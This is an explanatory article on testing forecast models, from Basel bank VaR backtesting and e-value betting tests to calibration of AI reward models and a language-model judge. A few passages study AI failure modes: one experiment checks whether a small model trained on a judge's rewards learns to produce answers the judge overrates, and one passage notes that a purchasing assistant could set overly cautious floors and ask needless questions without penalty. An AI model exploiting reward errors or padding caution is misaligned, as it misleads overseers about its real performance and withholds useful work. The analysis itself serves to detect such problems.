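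Ordinary reward models give a score with no indication of how certain it is. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a range of plausible reward models instead of a single one and update that range after each comparison. In simulated control tasks, the resulting probabilities were at least as well calibrated as those of four other methods.

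### When the AI's behaviour changes

A preference model can be well calibrated on a fixed set of examples and overconfident about the actions an AI uses it to choose. Suppose 20 chairs would all please the owner equally, and the model's predicted ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the AI buys the chair with the highest predicted rating, that prediction will be about 9 points too high on average. An AI trained to get high scores from a reward model has many more chances to find such errors.

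In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration during training of this kind. Their judge, built on a language model with 27 billion parameters, estimated the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze it, and then used its probabilities as the reward for training a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. They also checked each of the 25,600 training answers against an answer key, but did not use the results in training.

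The judge's ECE on these answers was 0.074. A second judge, built on the same language model but using its ordinary output probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141 in its own training run. The first judge's average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the small model was learning to produce answers that the judge overrated.

Calibration was worse when the problems changed. On 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed before training, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but 17% were correct. In a separate test on code, 74% of the answers to which it gave a probability above 90% were correct. Refitting the calibration on 100 labelled code answers reduced the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

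This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a short experiment with one small model and a single training run. Mathematics also has correct answers, whereas an owner's ratings can be inconsistent. The results on hard problems suggest that the firm should collect some fresh ratings whenever the assistant starts making a new kind of purchase, even if its overall calibration looks good.

### Comparing two models

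When the supplier offers a new preference model, the firm needs to know whether it is better than the old one. Nolde and Ziegel propose comparative backtests, which score both models on the same outcomes and test the average difference between their scores. Comparing two separate exception counts is a poor way to judge which model is better.

For a 1% rating floor q, a suitable score is

score = max(q − R, 0) − 0.01 × q

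with lower scores better. The model gains a hundredth of a point for each point by which it raises the floor, and loses a full point for each point by which a rating misses it. Suppose the firm records both models' floors for 250 audited purchases:

| | Average floor | Exceptions | Average miss | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 3 | 10 points | −70 |
| New model | 60 | 5 | 9 points | −105 |

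The new model has more exceptions but a better score, because its floors are much more informative. It leads by about 0.14 points per purchase. If the two models' exceptions fell on different purchases, that lead is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck.

The new model passes if the supplier only has to avoid being shown to be worse. It fails if the supplier has to show that it is better, because its lead is smaller than the 1.645 standard errors required by a one-sided test at the 5% level. At the same rate, reaching that threshold would take about 380 audits. Nolde and Ziegel favour the stricter rule for banks that want to replace an established standard model with their own, because it limits the chance of approving an inferior one. In an ordinary backtest, a model passes unless the data show that it is wrong, so a bank can pass merely because it has too little data.

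A comparative test cannot show whether the better model is good enough to buy anything unsupervised. It also uses ratings of purchases made using the old model, and the new model might have bought different chairs.

### Checking after every audit

So far the firm has run its tests only at the end of the year. Ordinary tests are designed to be run once, and repeating them after each audit raises the chance of rejecting a perfect model. For the one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, that chance is 4.1% when the firm runs the test once, after 250 audits. If the firm runs it after every audit and stops at the first rejection, the chance rises to about 15% within the year and keeps growing for as long as the firm continues.

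A betting process avoids this. The firm starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the model at each audit, multiplying the stake by

1 + L × (I − 0.01)

where I is 1 for an exception and 0 otherwise, and L is the size of the bet. With L = 2, a pass multiplies the stake by 0.98 and an exception multiplies it by 2.98. If the chance of an exception really is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. A result that Ville published in 1939 then says that the probability of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The firm can sound an alarm at 20 and look as often as it likes, for as many years as it likes, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

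In Case A, with seven exceptions and 243 passes, the final stake is

2.98⁷ × 0.98²⁴³ ≈ 15.4

which is below 20, so a firm that looked only on the last day would see no alarm. But the alarm counts if the stake reaches 20 at any point. If the seventh exception came at audit 237 or earlier, the stake was above 20 at that moment, and later passes brought it back down.

If a model's true exception rate is 3%, this bet raises the alarm within 250 audits about 62% of the time, almost as often as a year-end test that rejects at seven exceptions. Half of the time, the alarm comes by audit 182. A perfect model triggers it about 2% of the time in the first year. These results are unusually good because L = 2 is close to the best possible bet against a 3% rate. The bet would do worse against other errors.

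In Case B, the bet doesn't suit the fault. The first 100 passes reduce the stake to 0.13, the four exceptions raise it to 10.5, and it ends the year at 0.55 without an alarm. The firm can change L from one audit to the next if it sets each bet before seeing the result. If it raised L to 20 for the audit right after an exception, the stake would pass 20 at the third exception, on audit 103. But the stake would then fall more after each isolated exception, and Case A would end at 3.7 instead of 15.4.

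A bet can also take severity into account. Suppose the assistant records a floor of 62 and predicts that ratings below it will average 55, which is a miss of 7 points. The firm bets 2% of its stake at each audit. Each unit bet pays the number of points by which the rating fell below the floor, divided by 0.07 (1% of the predicted average miss). The bet is still fair if the floor and the predicted average are both right. A rating of 60 would multiply the stake by about 1.6 and a rating of 20 by about 13, whereas the simple count would multiply it by 2.98 in both cases.

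### How well betting works for banks

Wang and colleagues developed the original versions of these tests for VaR and expected shortfall. They prove that no bet of this type can test expected shortfall without further information, so the bank also has to report VaR. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the need for a VaR forecast by assuming a family of models for the losses.

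Wang and colleagues adjust the size of the bet by finding what would have made the stake grow fastest on past results. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated records of 500 days, with these results for a 1% VaR:

| Bank's forecasts | Stake reaches 2 | Stake reaches 10 | Average days to reach 10, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a normal distribution, which understates extreme losses | 97.0% | 75.0% | 287 |
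| Correct | 15.0% | 0.2% | 441 |
| Correct, then reported 10% too low | 38.3% | 4.5% | 347 |

The method reliably detected the badly wrong model, but it usually failed to detect a bank that reported 10% less than the correct figure. It also loses some statistical power because it assumes so little about the losses. In another simulation, where volatility changed suddenly, it raised the alarm up to about 30 days later than a method that used the bank's own volatility model.

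Detection was slower on real data. Wang and colleagues tested expected shortfall forecasts for the NASDAQ share index from January 2005. Against forecasts that assumed a normal distribution, the stake took 713 trading days to reach 10, by which time the financial crisis was beginning. Against forecasts from a more realistic model it took 2,889 days, and when those forecasts were raised by 10% it never reached 10. Ruodu Wang, one of the method's developers, considers this last result correct, because a regulator doesn't want to punish caution.

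The design firm would also object to excessive caution, so it could place a second bet in the opposite direction. With L = −1, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.01 and an exception cuts it by 99%, so 302 clean audits in a row would set off the alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the firm should split its initial stake between the two bets and monitor their combined value.

A good record can also delay detection. A year with two exceptions leaves the L = 2 stake at 0.06. If the owner's preferences then change and the exception rate rises to 3%, the stake will take about 440 audits to reach 20, compared with about 230 from a stake of 1. Resetting the stake to 1 every January would solve this, but would allow another 5% chance of a false alarm each year. Wang and colleagues instead base the bet on a rolling window of recent results. While the forecasts look sound, the bet stays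 close to zero, so the stake hardly shrinks, and it grows once exceptions become more common.

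## How bank regulators set zones and penalties

All these tests measure how strong the evidence against a model is, but they don't determine what should happen to the model. Because no single cut-off separates accurate models from inaccurate ones well enough, the Basel Committee defined three zones in 1996. In the green zone a bank carries on as before, in the middle zone it normally has to hold more capital, and in the red zone the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. The middle zone is yellow in the 1996 text and amber in the current rules.

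### Where the zones begin

The Committee based the zones on the binomial distribution of exceptions for an accurate model over 250 days. For each number of exceptions, it calculated the cumulative probability, meaning the chance of that many or fewer. Amber begins at five exceptions, the first count with a cumulative probability of at least 95%. The probability is 89.22% for four exceptions and 95.88% for five. Red begins at ten, the first count to reach 99.99%, since the probability for nine is 99.97%.

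Because the count that crosses the 95% line belongs to amber, an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year, and not 5% as the rule might suggest. It reaches red about once in 4,000 years. The Committee's table of error rates also gives the chance that a less accurate model lands in each zone:

| Days the model really covers | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
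|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee wrote that an inaccurate model has only a small chance of getting a green result. That is fair for a model with 97% coverage, but not for one with 98%.

For other sample sizes, supervisors are supposed to redo the calculation with the same two percentages. Over 500 days, amber would begin at nine exceptions and red at 15. The red threshold falls from 4% of days to 3% because a proportionally smaller excess is convincing when there is more data.

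### The 1996 penalties

Under the 1996 rules, the supervisor multiplied a bank's modelled risk by at least 3 to get its capital requirement. Exceptions beyond the green zone added to that multiplier:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Addition to the multiplier of 3 | Rise in capital | Addition needed if results are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.00 | none | – |
| 5 | 0.40 | 13% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 17% | 0.53 |
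| 7 | 0.65 | 22% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 28% | 0.88 |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | 33% | 0.99 |

(Campbell's survey condenses this schedule into a formula, which only approximates it.)

The Committee reasoned that five exceptions in 250 days suggest the reported figure covers only 98% of days, so the first addition to the multiplier should be large enough to turn a 98% figure into a 99% one. If results follow a normal distribution, the 98% cut-off is 2.05 standard deviations below the average and the 99% cut-off is 2.33. The ratio is about 1.13, and raising a multiplier of 3 by 13% adds about 0.40.

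The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to the other counts, and the schedule follows it closely. This is a little surprising, because the Committee said that concern about "fat tails" was also an important factor in choosing the figures. Fat tails make extreme losses more common than under a normal distribution, so the cut-offs lie further apart, but the published additions contain hardly any margin for this. With Student's t with four degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed distribution, the first step would have to be about 0.75.

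The penalties do not fully cancel the benefit of reporting too low a VaR. A bank that reports its 3% VaR as its 1% VaR cuts its capital by about 19% before any penalty. If results are normally distributed, exceptions are independent and the supervisor always applies the penalty schedule, the bank would still hold about 4% less capital than a bank with an accurate model, averaged over the possible exception counts. The supervisor would have to do more than apply the schedule to remove that gain.

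The steps are also uneven, since the fifth exception adds the most to the multiplier and the eleventh adds nothing. A model that covers only 95% of days would need an addition of about 1.24, more than the maximum. The Committee relied on the supervisor's power to forbid the use of models that bad.

### Who has to prove what

Under the 1996 text, the addition applies in the amber zone unless the bank can show that its model is "fundamentally sound". The Committee did not want the additions to be purely automatic, because that could punish banks for bad luck.

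As evidence, a bank in the amber zone could offer backtests of separate parts of its trading business, tests at other probability levels, and a written explanation of each exception. The supervisor could also consider how far the losses exceeded VaR and how well the bank manages its risks overall.

In the red zone, the supervisor should automatically raise the multiplier from 3 to 4, start looking for the cause and make the bank begin improving its model immediately.

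The burden of proof differs between the zones because only a red result is strong evidence of a bad model by itself. Suppose again that 90 of 100 models are accurate and ten have a true exception rate of 3%. In a typical year, about two models would be in red, and both would almost certainly be bad. About ten accurate models and six or seven bad ones would be in amber, so more than half of the banks in that zone would have done nothing wrong. Having to prove this is a burden on them, but they have the trading records and the supervisor doesn't.

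The current rules are firmer about the amber zone. According to the Basel Committee's backtesting chapter, the supervisor "will impose" a higher capital requirement on a bank in that zone, and the number of exceptions should generally inform the size of the increase. The Committee still tells supervisors to encourage the bank to present more information before they act.

### Four kinds of explanation

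The 1996 text sorts the possible causes of an exception into four classes, each with a different response:

- *Basic integrity of the model*: the bank's systems miss some of its risk or calculate it wrongly, for example because an overseas office reports its positions incorrectly. The addition should apply, and the model may need a substantial review.
- *Insufficient precision*: the model treats some instruments too crudely, perhaps by leaving out the spread between two interest rates. Every model does this sometimes, so the addition applies if this bank's model seems more prone to it than others.
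- *Bad luck or unexpected markets*: the day was one of the 1% that even an accurate model misses, or prices moved further, or less in step, than past data suggested. The Committee expected this to happen to every model from time to time.
- *Trading during the day*: the bank changed its positions after calculating VaR and lost money on the change. The model may be sound, but the supervisor should still consider the addition.

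The Committee generally thought higher capital was appropriate when a bank's exceptions came from a problem it could correct, but treated a burst of volatility that nearly all models fail to predict differently. A supervisor can check a bank's claim that the markets caused its exceptions, because other banks with similar positions should have had exceptions in the same week.

The most serious class of problem doesn't necessarily produce the most exceptions. One of the Committee's examples of an integrity problem is a computer that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225. If the error is in an estimate of variance, VaR is about 5% too low and the exception rate rises from 1% to roughly 1.4%. The bank would still be in the green zone about three years in four. Supervisors are more likely to find such a mistake by reading the explanation for a single exception than by counting exceptions.

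### When the whole market changes

One sudden rise in market volatility can cause ten exceptions, because a model fitted to the calmer past may fail several times in a few weeks before the bank can update it. The 1996 text says this could happen to an accurate model, and suggests that the supervisor might only require the bank to take account of the change as quickly as it can. But it limits this allowance to "the most extraordinary circumstances", and otherwise commits supervisors to automatically increasing the multiplication factor for a model in the red zone.

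The current version is narrower in one respect, because it applies only when models at several banks fail together, for instance during severe cross-border stress. The supervisor may then let the affected trading desks keep using their models while updating them.

### The current multipliers and desk limits

In the current standard, the multiplier starts at 1.50 instead of 3. It rises to 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92 for five to nine exceptions, and to 2.00 for ten or more. These are almost half the old figures, so the percentage increases are nearly the same. But the multiplier now applies to expected shortfall in stressed markets, which is usually larger than ordinary VaR. Supervisors can raise the multiplier further for weaknesses in how the bank runs its models.

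In the red zone, the supervisor must either raise the multiplier or withdraw permission to use the model. The supervisor can also withdraw permission in the amber zone if there are severe problems with the model's integrity.

The bigger change is that each trading desk, a group of traders with its own business, must now qualify separately to use the bank's own model. Every desk compares its daily results with two VaR figures, one that losses should exceed on 1% of days and one they should exceed on 2.5%. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions against the first figure or more than 30 against the second within 12 months, the bank must calculate capital for all the desk's positions with the standardised approach, the regulator's fixed formula.

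Both limits are loose, allowing 4.8 times the expected number of exceptions. A desk with an accurate model would exceed the first limit about once in 500,000 years, but a desk whose losses exceed its 1% VaR on 5% of days would stay within it about half the time. The limits may be loose because a large bank has many desks. If a bank had 50 desks with accurate models and each lost permission to use its model at five exceptions, about five desks would lose permission every year by chance.

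The rules also let a bank use models only if at least 10% of its market-risk capital requirement comes from desks that qualify to use them. The bank has to check this every quarter. A new model needs a year of test results before the supervisor can approve it.

### The profit-and-loss attribution test

A bank usually values its positions with two systems. The front office, where the traders work, uses detailed pricing models, while the risk department often uses simpler ones that can handle thousands of scenarios. A simpler model may leave out something that affects the trading desk's results, and a year of exception counts could easily fail to show it.

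The profit-and-loss attribution test therefore compares the two systems directly. Each day the bank takes the previous evening's positions and the market movements that followed, and calculates the profit or loss once with each system. Neither calculation involves a forecast, so the test checks whether the risk model gets the day's result right when it is given the actual market movements.

The bank calculates two statistics from the latest 250 days. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two systems agree when ranking the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the two sets of results without matching them by day. For each possible amount, the bank finds the share of days with that result or a worse one under each system, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

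| Zone | Spearman correlation | | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and | below 0.09 |
| Amber | any other combination | | |
| Red | below 0.70 | or | above 0.12 |

Each day counts for 0.004 in the second statistic, so green allows a difference of up to 22 days and red begins at 31.

A desk needs to pass on both measures because each can miss an obvious fault. If the risk model halved every profit and loss, the rankings would agree perfectly, but with normally distributed results the second measure would be about 0.16, well into the red zone. A model that produced the right distribution of results on the wrong days would do well on the second measure and fail the first.

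Smaller errors can pass both tests. If the risk model made every result 20% too small, the correlation would still be perfect and the second statistic would be only about 0.05. The desk's VaR would also be 20% too low, which would produce about eight exceptions a year at the 1% level. That is about three times the expected number, but usually within the desk's limit of 12. The bank-wide backtest has a much lower threshold, but it would detect the error only if the desk was large enough to affect the bank's total result.

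If the risk model and the front office take prices from different suppliers or at different times of day, the bank may use the front office's data in the risk model for this test, but not the reverse. It must document and justify the change.

### Losing a model and getting it back

A desk in the red zone of the attribution test has to use the standardised approach. A desk in the amber zone keeps its model but adds a surcharge to the bank's capital requirement.

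To get its model back, a desk must reach the green zone of the attribution test and have stayed within the limits on exceptions for the past 12 months. Moving from red to amber isn't enough, so a desk with a correlation of 0.75 keeps its model if it has fallen from green but stays on the formula if it has climbed from red. This stops desks near the boundary from switching back and forth, and makes it harder for a desk to return to its model after one lucky quarter.

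These penalties are practical because the bank already has to calculate capital under the standardised approach. If a supervisor withdraws approval for a model, the desk still has a capital figure and can keep trading.

### The 2020 market shock

In early 2020, as COVID-19 spread, markets moved far more than models fitted to the previous year had predicted. Bank of America had seven exceptions in the first quarter, according to *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*. An accurate model would average about 0.6 per quarter. The bank had no exceptions in the second quarter.

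Under the 1996 schedule, seven exceptions raise a bank's capital requirement by 22%. The count covers 12 months, so the increase can continue long after markets have calmed down. VaR also rises as the model takes in the new volatility, which raises the requirement further. A bank can respond by cutting its trading, which supervisors don't want during a panic.

Several authorities therefore gave banks relief. In April 2020 the European Central Bank lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets for each bank, to compensate for the part that rises with exceptions. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase against capital they held for risks outside their VaR models. In June an amendment to EU law, Regulation 2020/873, allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model.

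The first two measures reduced the consequences of exceptions without changing how they were counted. The EU amendment changed which exceptions counted, so supervisors had to decide whether the model or the market caused each one, a judgment that is harder to make and more open to lobbying.

### Higher multipliers in 2026

Exceptions became common again in 2026. *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* reports that Goldman Sachs had two exceptions in the second quarter of 2025 and one in the fourth. *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* (Walker, 2026) found that Goldman was the worst affected in the first quarter of 2026, when JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had exceptions. *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026) reports that the number of exceptions at US banks more than doubled in the third quarter, and that Bank of America and Goldman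 received higher multipliers.

US rules still use the 1996 schedule, so each of the two banks must have had at least five exceptions in the preceding year. By the end of September 2026, Goldman's two exceptions from spring 2025 had dropped out of the 12-month count. At least four of its exceptions must therefore have come in 2026.

Because so many banks were affected in the same quarters, volatile markets are a more likely cause than separate faults in each bank's model, but the two multipliers still rose. Other banks traded through the same markets without reaching that point, perhaps because they had better models, safer positions or luck.

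A single day can also determine whether a bank is in the amber zone. Barclays had exactly five exceptions in 2025, and one in November kept it in amber, according to a Risk.net summary that appears alongside *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*.

### Where the new rules stand

The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, and they have been slow to adopt the desk-level tests. US regulators proposed the tests in July 2023, met strong opposition, and replaced the whole package on 19 March 2026. The new proposal would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets and to others that trade heavily.

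The proposal would make the standardised approach the default and let a bank use models only on desks its supervisor has approved. It would keep the backtests, the attribution test and the three zones, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's summary. For the first three years, a desk that failed the attribution test would neither lose its model nor pay a surcharge, which would give banks time to align the two valuation systems the test compares. The grace period would not apply to backtesting.

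The agencies estimate that the proposal would raise market-risk-weighted assets, the figure from which they calculate capital for trading, from $453 billion to $546 billion at the largest bank holding companies. Another law firm's analysis, Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), reproduces these figures and adds that planned changes to the regulators' stress tests would work in the opposite direction. The agencies accepted comments until 18 June 2026 and proposed no starting date. Buttle's report shows that in November US banks were still incurring penalties under the old system.

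Europe has repeatedly delayed its version of the new market-risk requirements, partly to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage to American ones. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the requirements to January 2027. The same year, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed introducing the internal-model part in January 2028, a year after the rest of its package.

Few desks may face these tests even when the rules arrive. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported that risk managers expected a US-inspired reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly. (The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, or FRTB, produced the desk-level tests.) A bank will use a model only if the capital it saves is worth more than the cost of building the model and passing the tests. Exceptions do not affect capital for a desk that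 stays on the standardised approach.

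## How banks behaved under backtesting

A bank subject to these rules can cut its capital requirement by reporting a low VaR, or stay out of the amber zone by reporting a high one. Studies of banks' records have found evidence of both. In calm years most banks had far fewer exceptions than an accurate model would produce, and in crises they had far too many.

### Six American banks in 1998

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) provided the first direct evidence on VaR models in actual use. It used daily results and forecasts from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. Accurate models would have produced about 36 exceptions over the 3,640 days in the combined records, but the banks had 16.

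Fourteen of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. Accurate models would have produced about four in those months. In the rest of the period the banks had two exceptions, when 33 were expected. Some losses were far beyond VaR. One bank's three exceptions exceeded VaR by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of the bank's daily results.

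Berkowitz and O'Brien then compared the banks' models, which cover tens of thousands of positions, with a formula that uses only a bank's past daily results. In this formula, called GARCH, a surprisingly large gain or loss today raises the volatility forecast for tomorrow:

σ²(t) = a + b × σ²(t−1) + c × ε²(t−1)

Here σ(t) is the forecast standard deviation for day t, ε(t−1) is the previous day's surprise, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. VaR is 2.33 × σ(t) minus the expected profit.

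The formula produced 43 exceptions, much closer to the expected 36, and its average VaR was lower than the bank's own at five of the six banks. But it had 20 exceptions in the three crisis months, six more than the banks' models, and its exceptions also clustered at two banks. Even so, its losses beyond VaR totaled about the same, so a bank could have had similar protection with less capital. The comparison slightly favors the formula, because about a quarter of its forecasts were for days that Berkowitz and O'Brien had used to fit it.

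### Why reported VaR was too high

Canadian banks had even fewer exceptions. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 daily results from the country's six largest commercial banks from 1999 to 2005. They found two exceptions, whereas an accurate 1% VaR would have produced about 74. If the results were normally distributed, VaR would have to be about 50% too high to produce so few.

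Some banks overstated their VaR partly because they calculated it for each part of the business and added the figures together. US rules required this simple sum when banks combined VaRs from separate portfolios. Suppose two trading desks each have a VaR of $10 million, and their results are normally distributed and unrelated. One desk's gains often offset the other's losses, so the correct combined VaR is about $14 million. Adding the two figures gives $20 million, a loss the bank would exceed on only about one day in 2,000. Pérignon and colleagues also blame a failure to allow fully for diversification, along with extreme caution.

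Fees also made exceptions rarer, because the banks included them in their results but not in their VaR. As a rough correction, Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, which brought the average exception rate close to 1%. This probably overcorrects, since some of that profit came from trading. Yet the exception rates of the three most cautious banks hardly changed. They had less modelling experience than the others, so they may have added a safety margin because they did not trust their models.

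A low count therefore doesn't prove that a bank was cautious on purpose, or even that its model was sound.

### The 2008 crisis

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. The table shows each bank's exception rate and how much its average VaR and the standard deviation of its daily results rose from one period to the next.

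| Bank | Exception rate before the crisis | Exception rate in the crisis | Rise in average VaR | Rise in standard deviation of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 2.2 times | 16 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 1.9 times | 7.1 times |
| 5 | – | 2.7% | – | – |

The two banks with no exceptions before the crisis had the highest exception rates during it. Four banks are too few to establish a pattern, but a clean record was clearly no protection. (A few enormous losses account for much of the rise in the last column for banks 2 and 4.)

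Over the whole period, the exception rate was statistically consistent with 1% at four of the five banks, so their models would have passed a test that only counted exceptions. But almost all the exceptions came during the crisis, and tests of independence rejected all five models.

O'Brien and Szerszeń attribute the failures to VaRs that adjusted slowly. The banks based VaR on one to five years of past market movements, and their data were about a month out of date on average. Their VaRs varied mostly over periods longer than a quarter, while the size of their gains and losses varied mostly within a quarter. A GARCH formula fitted to each bank's results produced fewer exceptions in the crisis and no clustering, although it overreacted to large one-day losses.

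After the crisis, the banks became too cautious again. The later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), added the post-crisis years. According to Gordy and McNeil's summary, tests of the exception rate rejected every bank's VaR as too high before and after the crisis and too low during it.

The pattern extended beyond the United States. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found that seven large international banks also overstated VaR before and after the crisis. During the crisis, some still overstated it while others had too many exceptions. Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly records from 16 American, Canadian and European banks. An accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Their overall average of 0.54 was close to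 the expected figure only because the low and high periods offset each other.

Individual banks did much worse. La Caixa had eight exceptions in 2007 using clean data, which would have put a bank in the amber zone. UBS had 25 in its worst quarter, about two in every five trading days.

Calm markets can make a poor model look safe. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of $10 million every day, regardless of market conditions. While the standard deviation of its daily results is $2.15 million, it will almost never have an exception. If the standard deviation triples, losses will exceed VaR on about 6% of days, or 15 times a year. Ten years without exceptions would not have revealed this weakness, because a $10 million loss was unlikely while markets were calm. Banks' models do adjust, but FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* describes how they fell short again during the war in Ukraine.

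Other forecasters can have calm periods too. If 240 of the purchasing assistant's 250 audited purchases were routine reorders, a clean record supports letting it reorder supplies but is very weak evidence that it can furnish a second studio.

### The dispute over caution

Backtesting penalises a bank for too many exceptions but not for too few. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggested that this could encourage banks to report high VaRs. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, also cited asymmetric penalties as a cause of high VaRs and warned that overstated VaR could make banks less competitive. On this view, backtesting makes VaR forecasts less accurate by encouraging banks to inflate them.

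The opposing view is that a supervisor's job is to keep banks solvent, and that too much capital is a much smaller problem than too little. A supervisor who takes this view has no reason to punish a bank for a year without exceptions.

Fear of the higher multiplier does not fully explain banks' caution. A bank that overstates VaR by 50% raises its capital requirement by 50%, while the largest addition to the 1996 multiplier raises it by only a third. But overstating VaR may have been worthwhile if it kept supervisors away, especially as trading risk was a small part of most banks' capital needs. Begley and colleagues calculate that in 2008 the VaR-based requirement averaged 4.1% of tier-1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses first. None of these studies compares similar banks with and without penalties, so they cannot show how much of the caution the penalties caused.

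Cautious VaRs could still be informative. If a VaR were always exactly twice the right figure, anyone who knew this could simply halve it. At all four banks for which O'Brien and Szerszeń had enough pre-crisis data, days with a higher VaR tended to be followed by larger gains or losses. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.41, so VaR was useful at some banks and nearly useless at others. In a different sample, Pérignon and Smith found that VaR had little predictive power at banks using historical simulation.

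Caution in calm years offered limited protection later. Before the crisis, VaR was roughly twice the correct level, but the standard deviation of results then rose at least threefold. Capital provided a further margin. The 1996 rules multiplied a ten-day VaR by at least three, so the requirement was about 9.5 times the one-day figure, and an ordinary exception would use up only a small part of it. But at banks 2 and 4, the worst day's loss was more than 25 times the average one-day VaR during the crisis, so the margin was too small for such days.

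A forecaster penalised for exceptions but not for caution has a reason to make its forecasts too cautious. Banks that did this at least had to hold extra capital. A supplier whose purchasing assistant sets every floor 15 points too low faces no penalty unless the firm also counts the unnecessary questions the assistant asks.

### Under-reporting when capital is scarce

The same bank can overstate VaR in good times and understate it when it is short of capital. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed the effect of events that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. They estimate that this means the bank understated its VaR by about 20%. The effect was larger at banks with bigger trading businesses. It rose to 4.35 exceptions in the quarter after Lehman Brothers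 collapsed.

A shock that hit one bank especially hard could have both reduced its equity and made its model inaccurate, without any deliberate under-reporting. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at banks near the boundary of the amber zone. A bank just below the boundary has a strong reason to avoid another exception. A bank already above it faces much of the extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose by reporting a low VaR. The quality of a bank's model should not change suddenly at the boundary.

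Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. This fits the theory, but the first group contained only 24 quarterly records. Exceptions also cluster when models adjust slowly, so banks with many recent exceptions would tend to have more even if every bank reported honestly. The link with low equity is stronger evidence than the difference between the two groups, although neither proves intent in any particular case.

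### Changing the model

Banks can under-report VaR by choosing a model that gives a lower figure, without falsifying anything. Merrouche and colleagues studied the model choices of 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019. Reported VaR was about 10% higher when a bank used Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random market scenarios, than when it used other methods, such as replaying past movements. It was about 13% higher when the bank scaled up a one-day VaR instead of calculating the ten-day figure directly, and about 50% higher when it used more than the required year of data. The last estimate is the least certain, because only one bank changed its data period and the figure mostly reflects differences between banks.

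Banks with low equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. The less conservative simulation method and the direct ten-day calculation produced more exceptions, but outside crises there were rarely enough to trigger a penalty. The banks averaged 0.35 exceptions a quarter, and a bank enters the amber zone at an average of 1.25. A bank that starts with an overcautious VaR can therefore adopt a looser model and still pass.

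Merrouche and colleagues also found 252 broader model changes that supervisors had approved. About 60% of them reduced capital requirements. Some of these were probably improvements, since many VaRs had been too high. Low-equity banks were no more likely than others to get a looser model approved, but they were less likely to move to a tighter one. This suggests that the need for approval restrains banks, though the data do not include requests that supervisors refused. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), a related study of model revisions, found that penalties gave banks only weak incentives to improve their models and did not deter misreporting.

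JPMorgan's change of model in January 2012, which halved one unit's reported VaR, shows what can happen before a backtest reveals a problem. The unit had exceeded an internal cap on its VaR forecast, so it could get back under the cap either by reducing its positions or by changing how it calculated VaR. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, the portfolio then grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. Begley and colleagues put the eventual trading loss at about $6.2 billion.

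If the old VaR was right and the unit's results were normally distributed, losses would have exceeded the halved figure on about 12% of days, and the fifth exception would have come after 41 trading days on average, around the end of March. By then the portfolio had tripled. A count of exceptions for the whole bank would probably have risen more slowly, because other units' results would have diluted the unit's losses.

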